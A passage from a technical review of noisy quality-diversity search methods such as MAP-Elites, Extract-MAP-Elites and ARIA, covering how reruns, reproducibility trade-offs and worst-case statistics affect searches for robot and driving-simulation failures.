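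On a task like Walker, plain MAP-Elites could even score lower after correction than a search that only generates random controllers. Walker's descriptor is the contact of each foot with the ground, and small random changes in the starting pose can decide whether the robot stumbles. A controller that stumbles differently each time can fill several rare cells by luck. MAP-Elites then picks parents from those cells and produces more controllers of the same kind. If these controllers behave much alike on average, they will land in a few cells after the reruns, and most will drop out of the archive. Random generation also keeps lucky results, but it draws each controller independently, so those results don't affect later controllers.

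The 2025 benchmark used the same four robots, with ten replications and 1,024 runs per generation. Earlier studies of the arm had mostly added noise to fitness and descriptor together. Flageat and colleagues split it into two tasks with one kind of noise each, which makes the failures easier to explain. They ranked methods by the total fitness in the corrected archive:

- Plain MAP-Elites was among the worst on every task.
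- Fixed sampling did well on tasks with descriptor noise but poorly on harder control tasks such as Ant, where it explored too little.
- Deep-Grid was a strong competitor when descriptor noise was limited. It struggled on Ant and on the arm with a noisy descriptor, where the noise was too large for the cells.
- Adaptive sampling did well on the arm, which has only eight parameters, but not on tasks with more. It spent much of its budget on reruns, and it took orders of magnitude longer than the other methods.
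- Archive-sampling was one of the best methods on the three tasks where it could run.
- Extract-MAP-Elites matched the best method on every task and beat all of them on Ant.

Deep-Grid coped best with descriptor noise on the arm in the 2020 study but failed there in the 2025 study, and these results are hard to reconcile. Both papers give the noise as N(0, 0.01), and the 2025 grid had 256 cells compared with about 10,000 in 2020, so its wider cells should have made placement easier. The difference is probably partly due to how the studies measured success, since the 2020 study averaged over the candidates in a cell and the 2025 study checked only the top one. The 2025 measure is more relevant to a failure archive, because someone will replay that single candidate.

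Extract-MAP-Elites used significantly more runs per final elite than Archive-sampling on Walker and on the arm with a noisy descriptor, even though it reruns only part of the archive each generation. This is consistent with its preference for top-ranked candidates. The evidence for the method is good, but it comes from the group that designed it, on tasks the group had used before. The paper also compares methods only on how well they estimate fitness and descriptors, and it leaves out methods that reward candidates for behaving consistently.

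### Adding reruns to a policy-gradient search

A second experiment in the Extract-QD paper tests whether the same reruns help a stronger search, PGA-MAP-Elites, which improves neural-network controllers with policy gradients. This reinforcement-learning technique uses recorded experience to estimate which changes to a network would raise its score. Flageat and colleagues built Extract-PGA by combining PGA-MAP-Elites' way of producing candidates with the extraction, run histories and deep cells of Extract-MAP-Elites.

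PGA-MAP-Elites used all 128 runs in each generation to test new controllers, while Extract-PGA used 96 for new controllers and 32 for reruns. Extract-PGA had a higher corrected score on all three tasks (Walker, Ant and a running robot called Cheetah), with networks of 5,702 to 6,600 parameters. The benefit of better estimates therefore outweighed the loss of a quarter of the new candidates. The noise came only from the standard random starting positions and velocities, so the gain does not depend on artificially added noise.

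The grids here had 1,024 cells, so with 32 reruns per generation, each elite in a full grid is rerun at most once every 32 generations. Even this infrequent checking helped, presumably because an error that lasts 32 generations does less harm than a permanent one.

The gradient part carries over to failure search only when the candidate includes a policy to train. In the crash example, the search can improve the second car's network in the same way if the car follows one, but there is no policy to train if the candidate is just a starting position, a speed and a cut-in time. The extraction step does not use gradients, so it works with either kind of candidate.

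### How failure searches spend their runs

These benchmarks test robot control rather than failure search. No published failure search appears to use Archive-sampling or Extract-MAP-Elites yet. Recent failure searches mostly fix the number of runs in advance or rerun failures after the search.

*Generating Diverse Challenging Terrains for Legged Robots Using Quality-Diversity Algorithm* (Esquerre-Pourtère, Kim and Park, 2025), the closest work to the benchmarks, searched for terrain that makes legged robots fail. It ran every terrain 20 times with small random changes to the robot's starting state. Over those runs it averaged five of its descriptors, which measure how much each kind of error, such as stumbling or drifting off course, contributed to the total. Each iteration tested 200 terrains in 4,000 runs and took about 30 seconds. The full search used 4 million runs, took about eight hours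 on two graphics cards and ended with 930 terrains for a two-legged robot. Four million driving simulations at five minutes each would take one machine 38 years.

Their sixth descriptor records whether the robot's pelvis hit the ground in at least one of the 20 runs. This keeps rare falls visible, which an average might not, but it makes the label unstable. If a terrain has a 5% chance of causing a fall in each run, a set of 20 runs includes a fall 64% of the time, so a second set could easily move the terrain to another cell.

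Outside quality-diversity search, *Black-Box Bug-Amplification for Multithreaded Software* (2025) also uses fixed sampling. It searches for tests that trigger timing bugs, running each test 30 times and scoring it by how often it fails. The paper justifies this number by saying that 30 runs are generally enough for a stable estimate. That is reasonable for common failures, but a bug that appears in 1% of runs has about a three-in-four chance of not appearing in any of the 30.

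Rerunning only the tests that look bad reduces the total number of runs. *Constrained Co-evolutionary Metamorphic Differential Testing for Autonomous Systems with an Interpretability Approach* (2025) runs each test once, and twice more if the first run exceeds a violation threshold of 0.2. If one test in five exceeds the threshold, this averages 1.4 runs per test instead of three. The saving matters because each test takes about two minutes and each search makes 500 evaluations. The reruns catch many failures that only looked severe, but a scenario that fails in 40% of runs has a 60% chance of looking harmless the first time, and then it gets no second run. Adaptive sampling has the same weakness whenever it rejects a new candidate after a single run.

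Sorokin and colleagues rerun tests only after the search is over. They pick failing cells from a map of the results, take some of the failing tests from each cell, and run those several times in each of two simulators. In their example, a test counts as valid only if it fails every time in both. This filters out unreliable failures, but too late to change what the search explored.

*Parameter-Efficient Neuroevolution for Diverse LLM Generation*, which generates varied programs and stories, is the language-model study that borrows most directly from Extract-QD. It keeps three evaluations per entry, which is hard to reconcile with the number of model calls it reports. On a coding benchmark, it filled 41% of 1,024 cells, or about 420, so generating three outputs for each entry would take about 1,260 calls. The paper's cost comparison, which used a different model, lists 590. The lower count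 makes sense if each evaluation only rescores the same stored program, but rescoring would not measure the model's own randomness.

### Choosing a method

A team choosing how to divide its runs should first measure the noise by running a few dozen candidates repeatedly. If cells are at least eight standard deviations wide, one run puts about 81% of crashes in the right cell on two axes, and reruns are mainly useful for correcting severity. If cells are only half a standard deviation wide, no method can place crashes reliably with few runs. Raising the chance of correct placement to 64% on two axes would take 64 runs per crash. Doubling the cell width reduces that to 16 runs and loses only detail that the archive could not support anyway.

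Between these extremes, the choice depends on archive size and on how much time and compute each run takes. Archive-sampling suits fast simulators and small archives, where rerunning every stored candidate uses no more than about half of each generation's runs. Extract-MAP-Elites is the better default for larger archives or smaller batches, and Flageat and colleagues recommend it as a first choice for a new task. Fixed sampling makes sense when runs take very little time and compute, or when the team needs a failure rate for every candidate, not just those that survive.

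Deep-Grid is worth considering when repeating runs is impractical, provided that the noise is well below the cell width and similar scenarios produce similar crashes. Someone still has to rerun the scenarios it returns. The main practical disadvantage of adaptive sampling is that it does its runs in sequence, but a team with only one copy of the simulator has to do that anyway. It is still a poor choice for scenarios with many parameters.

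Suppose the crash team has time for 5,000 runs, about 26 hours on 16 simulators at five minutes per run. Fixed sampling with 32 runs per crash would test only 156 crashes for 100 cells. If the archive were full and held two crashes per cell, Archive-sampling would use all 5,000 runs on reruns alone in 25 generations. Extract-MAP-Elites would use 1,250 runs on stored crashes, about 12 per cell, and 3,750 on new ones, enough to run 1,875 new crashes twice each. An elite that lasted the whole search and received all of its cell's reruns would have about 14 runs, counting its first two, and roughly an 80% chance of being in the right cell. A crash that entered in the last generation would have only two runs and about a 50% chance.

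## Searching for candidates that behave the same way every time

Rerunning a crash gives a search a better estimate of which cell it belongs in, but does not make the crash steadier. Suppose two crashes both have an average impact speed of 0.65, the center of the cell for speeds of 0.6 to 0.7, with a standard deviation of 0.02 for one and 0.15 for the other. After 512 reruns of each, the team knows both averages to within about 0.01 and puts both crashes in the correct cell. The speed falls within that cell's range in 99% of runs of the steady crash, but only 26% of runs of the erratic one.

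Macé, Pierrot and colleagues (2023), in *The Quality-Diversity Transformer*, measured both properties on a simulated four-legged robot that walks to chosen points on a plane 30 units wide. For each of 100 target points, they ran the nearest stored controller ten times. Controllers from plain MAP-Elites missed the target by 6.4 units on average. Running every new controller several times before filing it made the filing more accurate and reduced the average miss to 5.1 units. But it did not make the controllers more consistent, as the average distance between the end points of two runs of the same controller rose from 3.8 to 4.5 units.

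### When a search can find steadier candidates

Selecting for steadiness works only if some candidates are steadier than others. Flageat, Janmohamed and colleagues point out that some noise affects every candidate equally. If the test software adds random error from the same distribution to every recorded impact speed, all crashes have the same variance and no search can lower it. The effect of random starting positions, however, depends on the candidate. A second car that cuts in with plenty of room may hit the agent at nearly the same speed wherever it starts, while one that aims for a closing gap may hit hard, graze the agent or miss.

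A team can check which case applies by rerunning 30 scenarios 20 times each and comparing their standard deviations. If the noise were normal and equal for all scenarios, these estimates would vary by only about 16% around a common value. Differences of a factor of two or three would mean that some scenarios really are steadier.

There may still be a limit to how consistently candidates can behave. Flageat, Janmohamed and colleagues suspect that their six-legged robot reached one, because its controller follows a fixed rhythm without sensing anything, so it cannot correct a bad start. Traffic scenarios may have a similar limit, since they cannot correct themselves either.

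Even if its noise stays the same, a candidate can become more consistent by moving toward the center of its cell. Selecting for severity tends to move candidates toward the edge instead. Faster impacts do more damage, so the worst crash in the 0.6 to 0.7 cell will often have an average speed just below 0.7. About half of its runs will then land in the next cell up, however accurately the team has measured the average.

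### How ARIA makes stored candidates more consistent

The Archive Reproducibility Improvement Algorithm, or ARIA, addresses both variance and position within the cell. Grillotti and colleagues designed it to run after a search has finished, on whatever collection the search returned. It takes a candidate and a target cell $C$ with center $c$, and scores each run as follows:

$$o_C(f,d)=\begin{cases} f & \text{if } d\in C\\ f_{\min}-\lVert d-c\rVert & \text{if } d\notin C\end{cases}$$

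Here $f$ and $d$ are the fitness and descriptor from that run, and $f_{\min}$ is the lowest possible fitness. A run that lands in the cell therefore always outranks one that misses. Runs inside the cell rank by fitness, and runs outside rank by how close they came to the center.

ARIA then improves the candidate with an evolution strategy, a method that estimates the best direction of change by trying many small random changes at once. One step works like this:

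1. Make many copies of the candidate $\phi$, each with a different random change: $\theta_s = \phi + \sigma\epsilon_s$, where $\epsilon_s$ is standard normal noise and $\sigma$ sets its size.
2. Run every copy once and rank the copies by the objective above.
3. Give each copy a weight $u_s$ according to its rank, and move the candidate toward the copies that ranked high:

$$\phi \leftarrow \phi + \eta\,\frac{1}{\sigma}\sum_s u_s\,\epsilon_s$$

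where $\eta$ is the step size.

Suppose the target is the cell for speeds of 0.6 to 0.7 and offsets of 0.3 to 0.4, with its center at (0.65, 0.35), and the lowest damage score is 0. Four of the copies might give these results:

| Copy | Impact speed | Offset | Damage score | Objective | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.66 | 0.34 | 0.58 | 0.58 | 2 |
| 2 | 0.63 | 0.36 | 0.61 | 0.61 | 1 |
| 3 | 0.58 | 0.35 | 0.50 | −0.07 | 3 |
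| 4 | 0.84 | 0.35 | 0.88 | −0.19 | 4 |

Copy 4 ranks last even though it had by far the worst crash, because it was the wrong kind of crash. A single lucky copy has little influence, since each step combines thousands of copies. Over many steps, the candidate moves to a region where most nearby scenarios land in the cell on most runs.

Grillotti and colleagues prove that a high average objective guarantees a minimum chance of landing in the cell:

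$$P(d\in C)\ \ge\ \frac{\mathbb{E}[o_C]-f_{\min}}{f_{\max}-f_{\min}}$$

When damage scores range from 0 to 1, an average objective of 0.5 means that at least half of the runs land in the cell. Because the update uses ranks instead of the objective, the result gives a reason to expect the method to work but does not guarantee it.

They also prove that raising this probability lowers an upper bound on the descriptor's variance. The main text calls it a lower bound, but the proof gives an upper bound, which the argument needs. The bound is loose, since on the crash grid it still allows an overall standard deviation of up to 0.47 for a crash that lands in its cell in 90% of runs.

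ARIA applies the procedure in two phases. In the improvement phase, it reruns each stored candidate, finds the cell that contains its average descriptor, and improves the candidate for that cell. In the completion phase, it picks an empty cell next to one it has already processed, copies the neighbor's candidate, and improves the copy for the empty cell. It repeats this until it has tried every cell. Some cells are unreachable, so Grillotti and colleagues count a cell as filled only if the candidate's average descriptor lies in it.

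### What ARIA achieved, and at what cost

They tested ARIA on the arm, Ant and Walker, each with a grid of 1,024 cells. The arm had the same Gaussian noise for every candidate, while Ant and Walker started from random joint positions and velocities. Every baseline received as many runs as the version of ARIA that used the most, and every search ran ten times. The table gives medians. The summed probability adds up each elite's chance of landing in the cell that contains its average descriptor.

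| Task | Measure | MAP-Elites | Filing by the average of 32 runs | ARIA, starting from a MAP-Elites archive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arm | Corrected QD-Score | 506 | 534 | 722 |
| Arm | Summed probability | 319 | 254 | 653 |
| Ant | Corrected QD-Score | 118 | 307 | 766 |
| Ant | Summed probability | 13 | 33 | 454 |
| Walker | Corrected QD-Score | 67 | 169 | 81 |
| Walker | Summed probability | 20 | 124 | 562 |

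ARIA also filled at least 50% more cells on every task than the corrected archive it started from. Its elites still often missed their cells. Each elite adds at most 1 to a similar score based on variance, and the grid has only 1,024 cells, so these totals imply that the average elite's chance of landing in its cell is 44% to 55% on Ant and 55% to 72% on Walker. For plain MAP-Elites, the upper limit on this chance remains 11% on Ant, while the variance score lowers it from 30% to 6% on Walker.

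On the arm, ARIA cannot have lowered the variance, because it is the same for every candidate. The variance score there reflects only the number of filled cells, and it was 48% higher than under MAP-Elites. The summed probability was 105% higher, so the average elite was about 39% more likely to land in its cell. If the arm's axes run from 0 to 1, the placement formula from earlier predicts that moving candidates from random positions in their cells to the exact centers would raise this probability by 40%, so centering alone can explain the improvement.

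By the same calculation, filing candidates by the average of 32 runs surprisingly made the average elite on the arm 24% less likely to land in its cell than under plain MAP-Elites. The search probably used the accurate averages to pick the fittest candidate in each cell, and that candidate often sat at the cell's border.

Making controllers more consistent can reduce their fitness. On Walker, the archive ARIA produced held fewer controllers with a fitness above 900 than the MAP-Elites archive it started from. Starting from a single well-trained controller gave a much better QD-Score of 248, so the weak result was partly due to the poor MAP-Elites archive. Grillotti and colleagues also tried a simpler objective that adds fitness and closeness to the center, without strictly prioritizing landing in the cell. On Walker it raised the QD-Score from 81 to 115 but lowered the summed probability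 from 562 to 373, and on the other two tasks it was worse on both measures.

ARIA used up to 430 million runs on the arm and on Ant, and up to 230 million on Walker, where it took 18.5 hours on one graphics card. On the arm and Ant, each target cell needs 100 steps of 4,096 runs, or 409,600 runs in total. A driving simulator that takes five minutes per run would need almost four years for one cell. A scenario with three parameters may need far fewer runs than a neural network with thousands. But Grillotti and colleagues used the same 4,096 runs per step even for the arm's eight parameters, so it is unclear how far a team could reduce the number.

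### Trading severity against steadiness

ARIA prioritizes landing in the cell over fitness. Flageat, Janmohamed and colleagues argue that no fixed priority is right, because the two goals often conflict. A fast gait may fall more often than a slow one, and which is better depends on the user's needs. They express the user's preference with two numbers, $\delta_f$ and $\delta_r$, where a gain of $\delta_r$ in reproducibility makes up for a loss of $\delta_f$ in fitness. In their experiments, they base the reproducibility $r$ on the standard deviation of the descriptor over repeated runs, and a smaller deviation means higher reproducibility.

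A search can use these numbers in several ways. The simplest is a weighted sum,

$$\tilde f = f + \frac{\delta_f}{\delta_r}\,r$$

(leaving out a tiny constant that prevents division by zero), which then takes the place of fitness in the usual MAP-Elites comparison.

The delta rule uses the numbers as tolerances. A newcomer replaces the elite in any of these cases:

- its fitness is higher by at least $\delta_f$, whatever its reproducibility;
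- it is at least as good on both measures;
- its fitness is lower by no more than $\delta_f$ and its reproducibility is higher by at least $\delta_r$.

Macé and colleagues had earlier proposed a stricter low-spread rule, under which a newcomer can enter an occupied cell only if it has both higher fitness and lower spread than the elite. They run each candidate ten times and file it in the cell where it landed most often, so it is never filed in a cell it did not reach. In the walking test, this cut the spread from 3.8 to 2.3 units and the average miss from 6.4 to 3.0.

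The delta rule reduces to the low-spread rule when both tolerances are too large ever to be met. Flageat, Janmohamed and colleagues instead describe the low-spread rule as the delta rule with both tolerances set to zero, but with $\delta_f = 0$, the first case of their formula lets in any newcomer with higher fitness, however erratic it is.

A search can also postpone the decision by keeping a Pareto front in each cell, the set of candidates that no other candidate beats on both measures. The user then compares the trade-offs and picks one candidate per cell.

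### One cell, four different elites

Suppose four crashes arrive in the order shown in the cell for speeds of 0.6 to 0.7. Each has an average speed of 0.65, and the team has chosen $\delta_f = 0.10$ in damage and $\delta_r = 0.05$ in the standard deviation of speed. Reproducibility is minus the standard deviation, so the weighted sum is the damage score minus twice the standard deviation. The consistency column covers only the speed axis.

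| Crash | Damage score | Standard deviation of speed | Cell consistency | Weighted sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H | 0.61 | 0.08 | 0.47 | 0.45 |
| J | 0.72 | 0.15 | 0.26 | 0.42 |
| K | 0.60 | 0.03 | 0.90 | 0.54 |
| L | 0.63 | 0.09 | 0.42 | 0.45 |

Selection by damage alone keeps J, the most severe but least consistent crash. The weighted sum keeps K. The low-spread rule keeps H, because J and L are more erratic and K is slightly milder.

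Under the delta rule, J replaces H because its damage score is 0.11 higher. K does not replace J because its damage score is 0.12 lower, which exceeds the tolerance of 0.10. L's score is only 0.09 lower than J's and L is steadier by 0.06, so it replaces J and stays in the cell. A Pareto front keeps all four because each crash that does more damage than another is also more erratic.

Under the delta rule, crashes J, K and L can replace each other indefinitely, so the elite depends on which one arrived last. If K arrives again, it replaces L because it is steadier by 0.06 and does only 0.03 less damage. J would then replace K, and L would replace J. The low-spread rule also depends on order, because any of these four crashes would have kept the cell if it had arrived first. The weighted sum, selection by damage alone and the Pareto front each give the same result in every order.

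All these rules also need an estimate of the spread, and a search can select lucky estimates of spread just as it selects lucky scores. If 100 equally erratic crashes are each run ten times, the lowest estimated standard deviation will typically be less than half the true value. With 32 runs each, it will be about 70%. Because the low-spread rule never reruns its elites, a crash that looked steady by luck is as hard to remove as one that looked severe by luck.

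### What the trade-off experiments found

Flageat, Janmohamed and colleagues built five methods from these ideas. Three run every new candidate 32 times and use either the weighted sum, the delta rule or a Pareto front. The other two use either the weighted sum or the delta rule with Archive-sampling, which reruns the stored candidates in every generation.

They first tried the five methods on artificial tasks in which a candidate's fitness determines how noisy its descriptor is. In two of these tasks, the fittest candidates are also very erratic. With a large fitness tolerance, all five correctly stopped at the best candidate before the erratic region, and with a small one they went on to the fittest. The older methods ended at the same place whatever the tolerances were.

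Another task has erratic candidates of middling fitness between the starting point and the best candidates. The low-spread rule got stuck because every path to a better candidate passes through a less steady one. Flageat, Janmohamed and colleagues set both tolerances to zero for this task, and the delta rule solved it, which confirms that the two rules differ with these settings.

The tolerances for Hexapod, Walker and Ant were set in advance at 10% or 20% of the typical range and were not tuned. The three methods that run each candidate 32 times reached higher corrected QD-Scores than earlier methods of that type on Walker and Hexapod, though for two of them the evidence on Hexapod is weak (p < 0.1). The Pareto front did best of the three. All three roughly matched the low-spread rule in reproducibility, but a search that ignored fitness found more reproducible controllers on Walker.

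A search that gives up some fitness for steadiness surprisingly ends with more total fitness. Flageat, Janmohamed and colleagues suggest that steady candidates serve as stepping stones that a search for fitness alone would discard. Part of the gain may have a simpler explanation. A steady candidate's position in the archive can be estimated more precisely from a given number of runs, so fewer elites should drop out when the archive is corrected.

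On Ant, the stepping stones seem to be erratic controllers instead, because reliable ones are rare and surrounded by ones that tend to fall. The methods that ran each candidate 32 times did poorly there, probably because fixed sampling discards these erratic controllers. Archive-sampling keeps some of them, and its weighted-sum version beat its plain version. Its delta-rule version solved the task in only some repetitions. Selecting for consistency from the start can therefore keep a search from reaching the most consistent candidates.

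These methods measure variation only in the descriptor, so a crash with a constant impact speed and offset would count as perfectly reproducible even if the damage varied widely. That matters to a safety team, and adding the spread of the damage score to the weighted sum would be an easy fix. It need not require extra runs in a search such as Extract-MAP-Elites, which already stores every result for each candidate. Flageat, Huber and colleagues note that their framework allows such a ranking but did not test it.

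### Steadier behavior as a side effect of gradients

Some searches produce more repeatable archives without selecting for repeatability. Flageat, Chalumeau and Cully compared plain MAP-Elites with PGA-MAP-Elites, which fills the grid the same way but creates half of its new controllers with policy gradients. Both ran each controller once. When the team reran the archives, PGA-MAP-Elites lost a smaller share of its QD-Score than MAP-Elites on three of four walking tasks. On one of those three, it also lost less than a search that averaged ten runs per controller. On the fourth task, a one-legged hopper, plain MAP-Elites lost about as little as PGA-MAP-Elites.

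The likely reason is how the method trains its critic, the network that predicts the reward an action will lead to. Training adds a small random error to each action, so the critic gives higher values to actions that still work when they are slightly off. When Flageat, Chalumeau and Cully varied the share of gradient mutations, the loss was similar at 25%, 50% and 75%, and higher with none.

Macé and colleagues found no such benefit. In their walking test, controllers from PGA-MAP-Elites had a spread of 4.0 units, against 3.8 for plain MAP-Elites. The spreads were also nearly equal on a two-legged runner. The two studies used different simulators and run lengths, and they measured different things, since QD-Score loss does not measure how much individual controllers vary. The results suggest that policy gradients make the recorded totals more trustworthy, but it is doubtful whether they make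 each controller steadier. Adding reruns also made Extract-PGA better than PGA-MAP-Elites, so gradients do not replace reruns.

Evolution strategies favor steady candidates more directly, because they move toward regions where many slightly different copies do well. A candidate that succeeds only under exact conditions has few successful neighbors. In *Enhancing MAP-Elites with Multiple Parallel Evolution Strategies*, Flageat, Lim and Cully (2023) ran 32 evolution strategies side by side. Each strategy tested 512 copies per generation and offered only the resulting new candidate to the archive. On two tasks with the four-legged robot, the archive lost about as little QD-Score as one built by averaging 32 runs per candidate, and far less than one built by plain MAP-Elites.

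When they also offered all the tested copies to the archive, the high loss returned. The archive then received more than 16,000 candidates per generation instead of 32, and each had been run only once and could be accepted by luck. Some of the benefit may therefore come from offering fewer candidates.

For a failure search, evolution strategies have an advantage over policy gradients because they work on any list of numbers, such as a cut-in time and a starting speed. But at five minutes per run, one step with 512 copies takes about 43 hours on one machine.

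### Repeatable failures and rare ones

Repeatable failures are much easier to debug. Suppose an engineer changes the agent's braking to fix a crash and wants to check that it worked. If the crash used to recur in 90% of runs, an agent that still had the fault would pass two runs in a row only 1% of the time. If it recurred in 10% of runs, the faulty agent would pass 29 runs in a row about 5% of the time. The engineer has to repeat those runs after every attempted fix.

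Selecting for steadiness removes an erratic failure only when a more repeatable one shares its cell, because candidates compete only within a cell. Two such failures are likely to share a cell if cells are defined by impact speed and offset, which record how the cars met but not why. One crash may happen every time because the gap is too short to brake in. Another, at the same speed and offset, may happen in one run in 20 because the laser scanner misses the second car. Every rule that rewards steadiness will rank the first crash higher, unless the team measures steadiness only over the runs that crash.

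The discarded crash may be the more dangerous one. If ordinary cut-ins are 1,000 times as common on the road as cut-ins with too short a gap, the scanner failure will cause 50 times as many crashes as the steady crash. A Pareto front would also discard it if runs without a crash count as zero damage, because its average damage would be lower than the steady crash's.

Making the scenario steadier with a method like ARIA carries a similar risk. ARIA changes the candidate, so the engineer gets a nearby scenario that crashes reliably, perhaps because the gap is now too short. That scenario helps with debugging only if the agent fails for the same reason as in the original. A team that wants both rare and repeatable failures can use steadiness to decide which crashes to debug first, and store the rare ones separately so that they don't compete with the repeatable ones for a cell.

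## Failures that happen in only some runs

When a scenario crashes in only some runs, a safety team needs to know how often it crashes and how bad the crash is. MAP-Elites compares candidates on a single fitness value, so a team that runs each scenario several times has to reduce the results to one number. That number can determine whether a rare crash stays in the archive.

### One number for many runs

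Suppose the team also scores runs without contact, as Huang and colleagues do. A near miss scores up to 0.5, depending on how close the cars came, and a crash scores more than 0.5. Three scenarios compete for one cell. The first causes a severe crash that scores 1 in 10% of runs and scores 0.1 in the rest. The second is a near miss that scores 0.5 in every run. The third always ends in a light scrape that scores 0.6.

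| Stored number | Severe crash in 10% of runs | Steady near miss | Steady scrape |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.19 | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| Worst of 10 runs (on average) | 0.69 | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| 95% quantile | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| Mean of the worst 20% of runs | 0.55 | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| Failure probability | 0.10 | 0 | 1 |

Ranking by mean score places a scenario that never causes damage above one that causes a severe crash in some runs. This is partly because the score includes near-miss points, which guide the search toward its first crash but don't represent damage. If runs without contact count as zero, the scenario with the severe crash has a mean of 0.10 and the near-miss scenario has a mean of 0. The mean is then the crash rate times the average damage per crash, which is a sensible basis for ranking if a team wants to reduce total damage. But it still gives the same value to a severe crash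 in one run out of ten and a crash with a tenth of the damage in every run.

Quantiles and tail averages look only at the bad runs. *Guarantees on Robot System Performance Using Stochastic Simulation Rollouts* (2023) uses their names from finance, value-at-risk and conditional value-at-risk. For a score $Y$ where higher is worse, the standard definitions are

$$\text{VaR}_\tau = \inf\{y : P(Y \le y) \ge \tau\}, \qquad \text{CVaR}_\tau = \frac{1}{1-\tau}\int_\tau^1 \text{VaR}_u\, du$$

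The quantile $\text{VaR}_\tau$ is the lowest score such that at least a share $\tau$ of runs score at or below it, and $\text{CVaR}_\tau$ is the average score of the runs above it. The quantile can jump when the failure rate changes only slightly. At the 95% level, it is 1 for a scenario with a severe crash in 6% of runs and 0.1 for one with the same crash in 4% of runs.

A tail average changes gradually, but it dilutes crashes that are much less frequent than the tail fraction. If the severe crash happened in 1% of runs, the mean of the worst 20% would be only 0.145. The tail average is also a rough estimate when there are few runs. With ten runs, the worst 20% is two runs, so the recorded value for a crash that happens in 10% of runs is 0.1, 0.55 or 1, with probabilities of 35%, 39% and 26%.

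The failure probability measures how often a failure happens and ignores how severe it is, so the scrape ranks above the severe crash. But *Guarantees on Robot System Performance Using Stochastic Simulation Rollouts* points out that this probability can be bounded much more tightly than the mean of a general score, because it is the mean of a variable that is either 0 or 1.

Storing several summaries of a solution's repeated runs takes almost no space. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) reports the worst run over the tested seeds, the mean of the worst fifth and the share of runs above a threshold, on the grounds that engineers get called out for the worst case, not the mean. A search still needs one rule for deciding which solution keeps a cell.

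Esquerre-Pourtère and colleagues combine several statistics in one rule. Their search for difficult terrain ran each terrain 20 times and scored it by

$$f = \sum_j \text{mean}(\text{pen}_j) - \sum_j \text{std}(\text{pen}_j) - 2u$$

where $\text{pen}_j$ is the robot's total penalty for one kind of error, such as stumbling, and $u$ is the share of runs in which its pelvis did not hit the ground. They set $u$ to zero if it never did. A terrain with one such fall in 20 runs therefore loses 1.9 points, and a terrain with a fall in every run loses none. The average fitness in the archive was about 4.7, so this is a large difference.

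Their grid has separate cells for terrains with and without a fall, so a single fall puts a terrain in a fall cell. It then competes with terrains where the robot falls more often, which the scoring favors. This suits their aim of finding terrains that cause the same failure reliably. A team looking for rare falls would have to change the last term of the score.

### The worst of n runs grows with n

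Keeping the worst of $n$ runs preserves the severity of a rare crash but loses its frequency. If a scenario crashes in a fraction $p$ of runs and the runs are independent, the chance of seeing at least one crash is

$$1-(1-p)^n$$

| Crash rate | 1 run | 10 runs | 100 runs | 1,000 runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.1% | 1% | 10% | 63% |
| 1% | 1% | 10% | 63% | over 99.9% |
| 10% | 10% | 65% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

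The severe crash in the earlier example beats the steady near miss 10% of the time with one run each, 52% with seven and 96% with 30, even though the scenarios themselves don't change. A worst-of-$n$ score therefore means little unless the archive also records $n$, and two scores are comparable only if $n$ is the same.

Comparing candidates by their worst scores is unfair when a search reruns stored candidates, because older candidates have had more runs. Under Archive-sampling, an elite that has survived 100 generations has had more than 100 chances to produce a severe crash, while a new candidate has had two. The elite's worst score can rise but never fall, so the elite becomes increasingly hard to replace, like a lucky elite in plain MAP-Elites. Comparing only the last ten runs of each candidate would be fairer, but the new candidate would then need ten runs too.

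### Ten runs against one

Amini and colleagues tested the worst-of-$n$ rule with random testing in three of their set-ups. One version ran each test once, while the other ran each test ten times and kept the worst fitness. For each version, they generated 50 random tests and repeated this 20 times, for a total of 1,000 tests. The table gives the number of tests that failed, leaving out two requirements that no test violated under Pylot.

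| Set-up | Requirement | One run per test | Worst of ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| CARLA, built-in autopilot | lane keeping | 203 | 611 |
| | distance to vehicles | 0 | 645 |
| | distance to static objects | 122 | 888 |
| | reaching the destination | 225 | 489 |
| CARLA, Pylot | lane keeping | 0 | 12 |
| | distance to vehicles | 19 | 66 |
| BeamNG, built-in autopilot | lane keeping | 240 | 669 |
| | distance to vehicles | 712 | 744 |
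| | distance to static objects | 325 | 328 |
| | reaching the destination | 129 | 227 |

The paper describes the result as significantly more failures, "ranging from 12 to 888", but those figures are the total failures found with ten runs. The number of additional failures ranges from 3 to 766.

Amini and colleagues used 10,000 simulations for the version with ten runs per test but only 1,000 for the version with single runs. With 10,000 simulations, single runs could have covered 10,000 different tests. At the same rate, they would have found about 2,400 lane-keeping failures in BeamNG instead of 240, compared with 669 for the worst of ten. Scaled this way, single runs would find more failures than the worst of ten for eight of the ten requirements in the table.

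This is what probability theory predicts. With $N$ simulations and randomly drawn tests, the expected number of failing tests is $N\,\mathbb{E}[p]$ for single runs and

$$\frac{N}{n}\,\mathbb{E}\left[1-(1-p)^n\right]$$

for $n$ runs per test. Since $1-(1-p)^n$ is never larger than $np$, rerunning cannot find more failing tests on average for the same cost. It loses little when failures are rare. If every test failed in 1% of runs, 10,000 simulations would find 100 failing tests with single runs and 96 with ten runs each. At a failure rate of 50%, the numbers would be 5,000 and 999.

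Chance could easily explain one of the two exceptions, Pylot's 12 lane-keeping failures against none, but not the other, which involves CARLA's built-in autopilot. If 645 of its 1,000 tests violated the distance to vehicles at least once in ten runs, at least 645 of the 10,000 runs failed, and 1,000 single runs should have produced about 65 failures, but they produced none. Amini and colleagues also report that only 66 of the 1,000 tests switched between pass and fail on that requirement, so most of the 645 would have failed in all ten runs, and a single run would have caught them. The figures for the autopilot are therefore hard to rely on.

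The experiment shows that a single run misses many failures that the same scenario can produce. Missing a failure matters more in a quality-diversity search than in random testing, because the search may have taken thousands of runs to reach a particular kind of scenario and cannot replace it with another random draw.

Amini and colleagues also tried to reduce the number of reruns. They trained one classifier to predict from a single run whether a test's fitness would vary, and another to decide after each further run whether to continue. Testing 1,000 scenarios then took 3,631 to 4,420 simulations instead of 10,000, and the worst fitness values lay between those of the two original versions. A simple rule based on the observed spread needed 4,153 to 7,391 simulations. The classifiers were trained on 1,000 tests run ten times each, so a team would start to save simulations overall only during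 its second campaign of this size. The classifiers may also need retraining for each combination of simulator and driving system.

### One scenario, two kinds of crash

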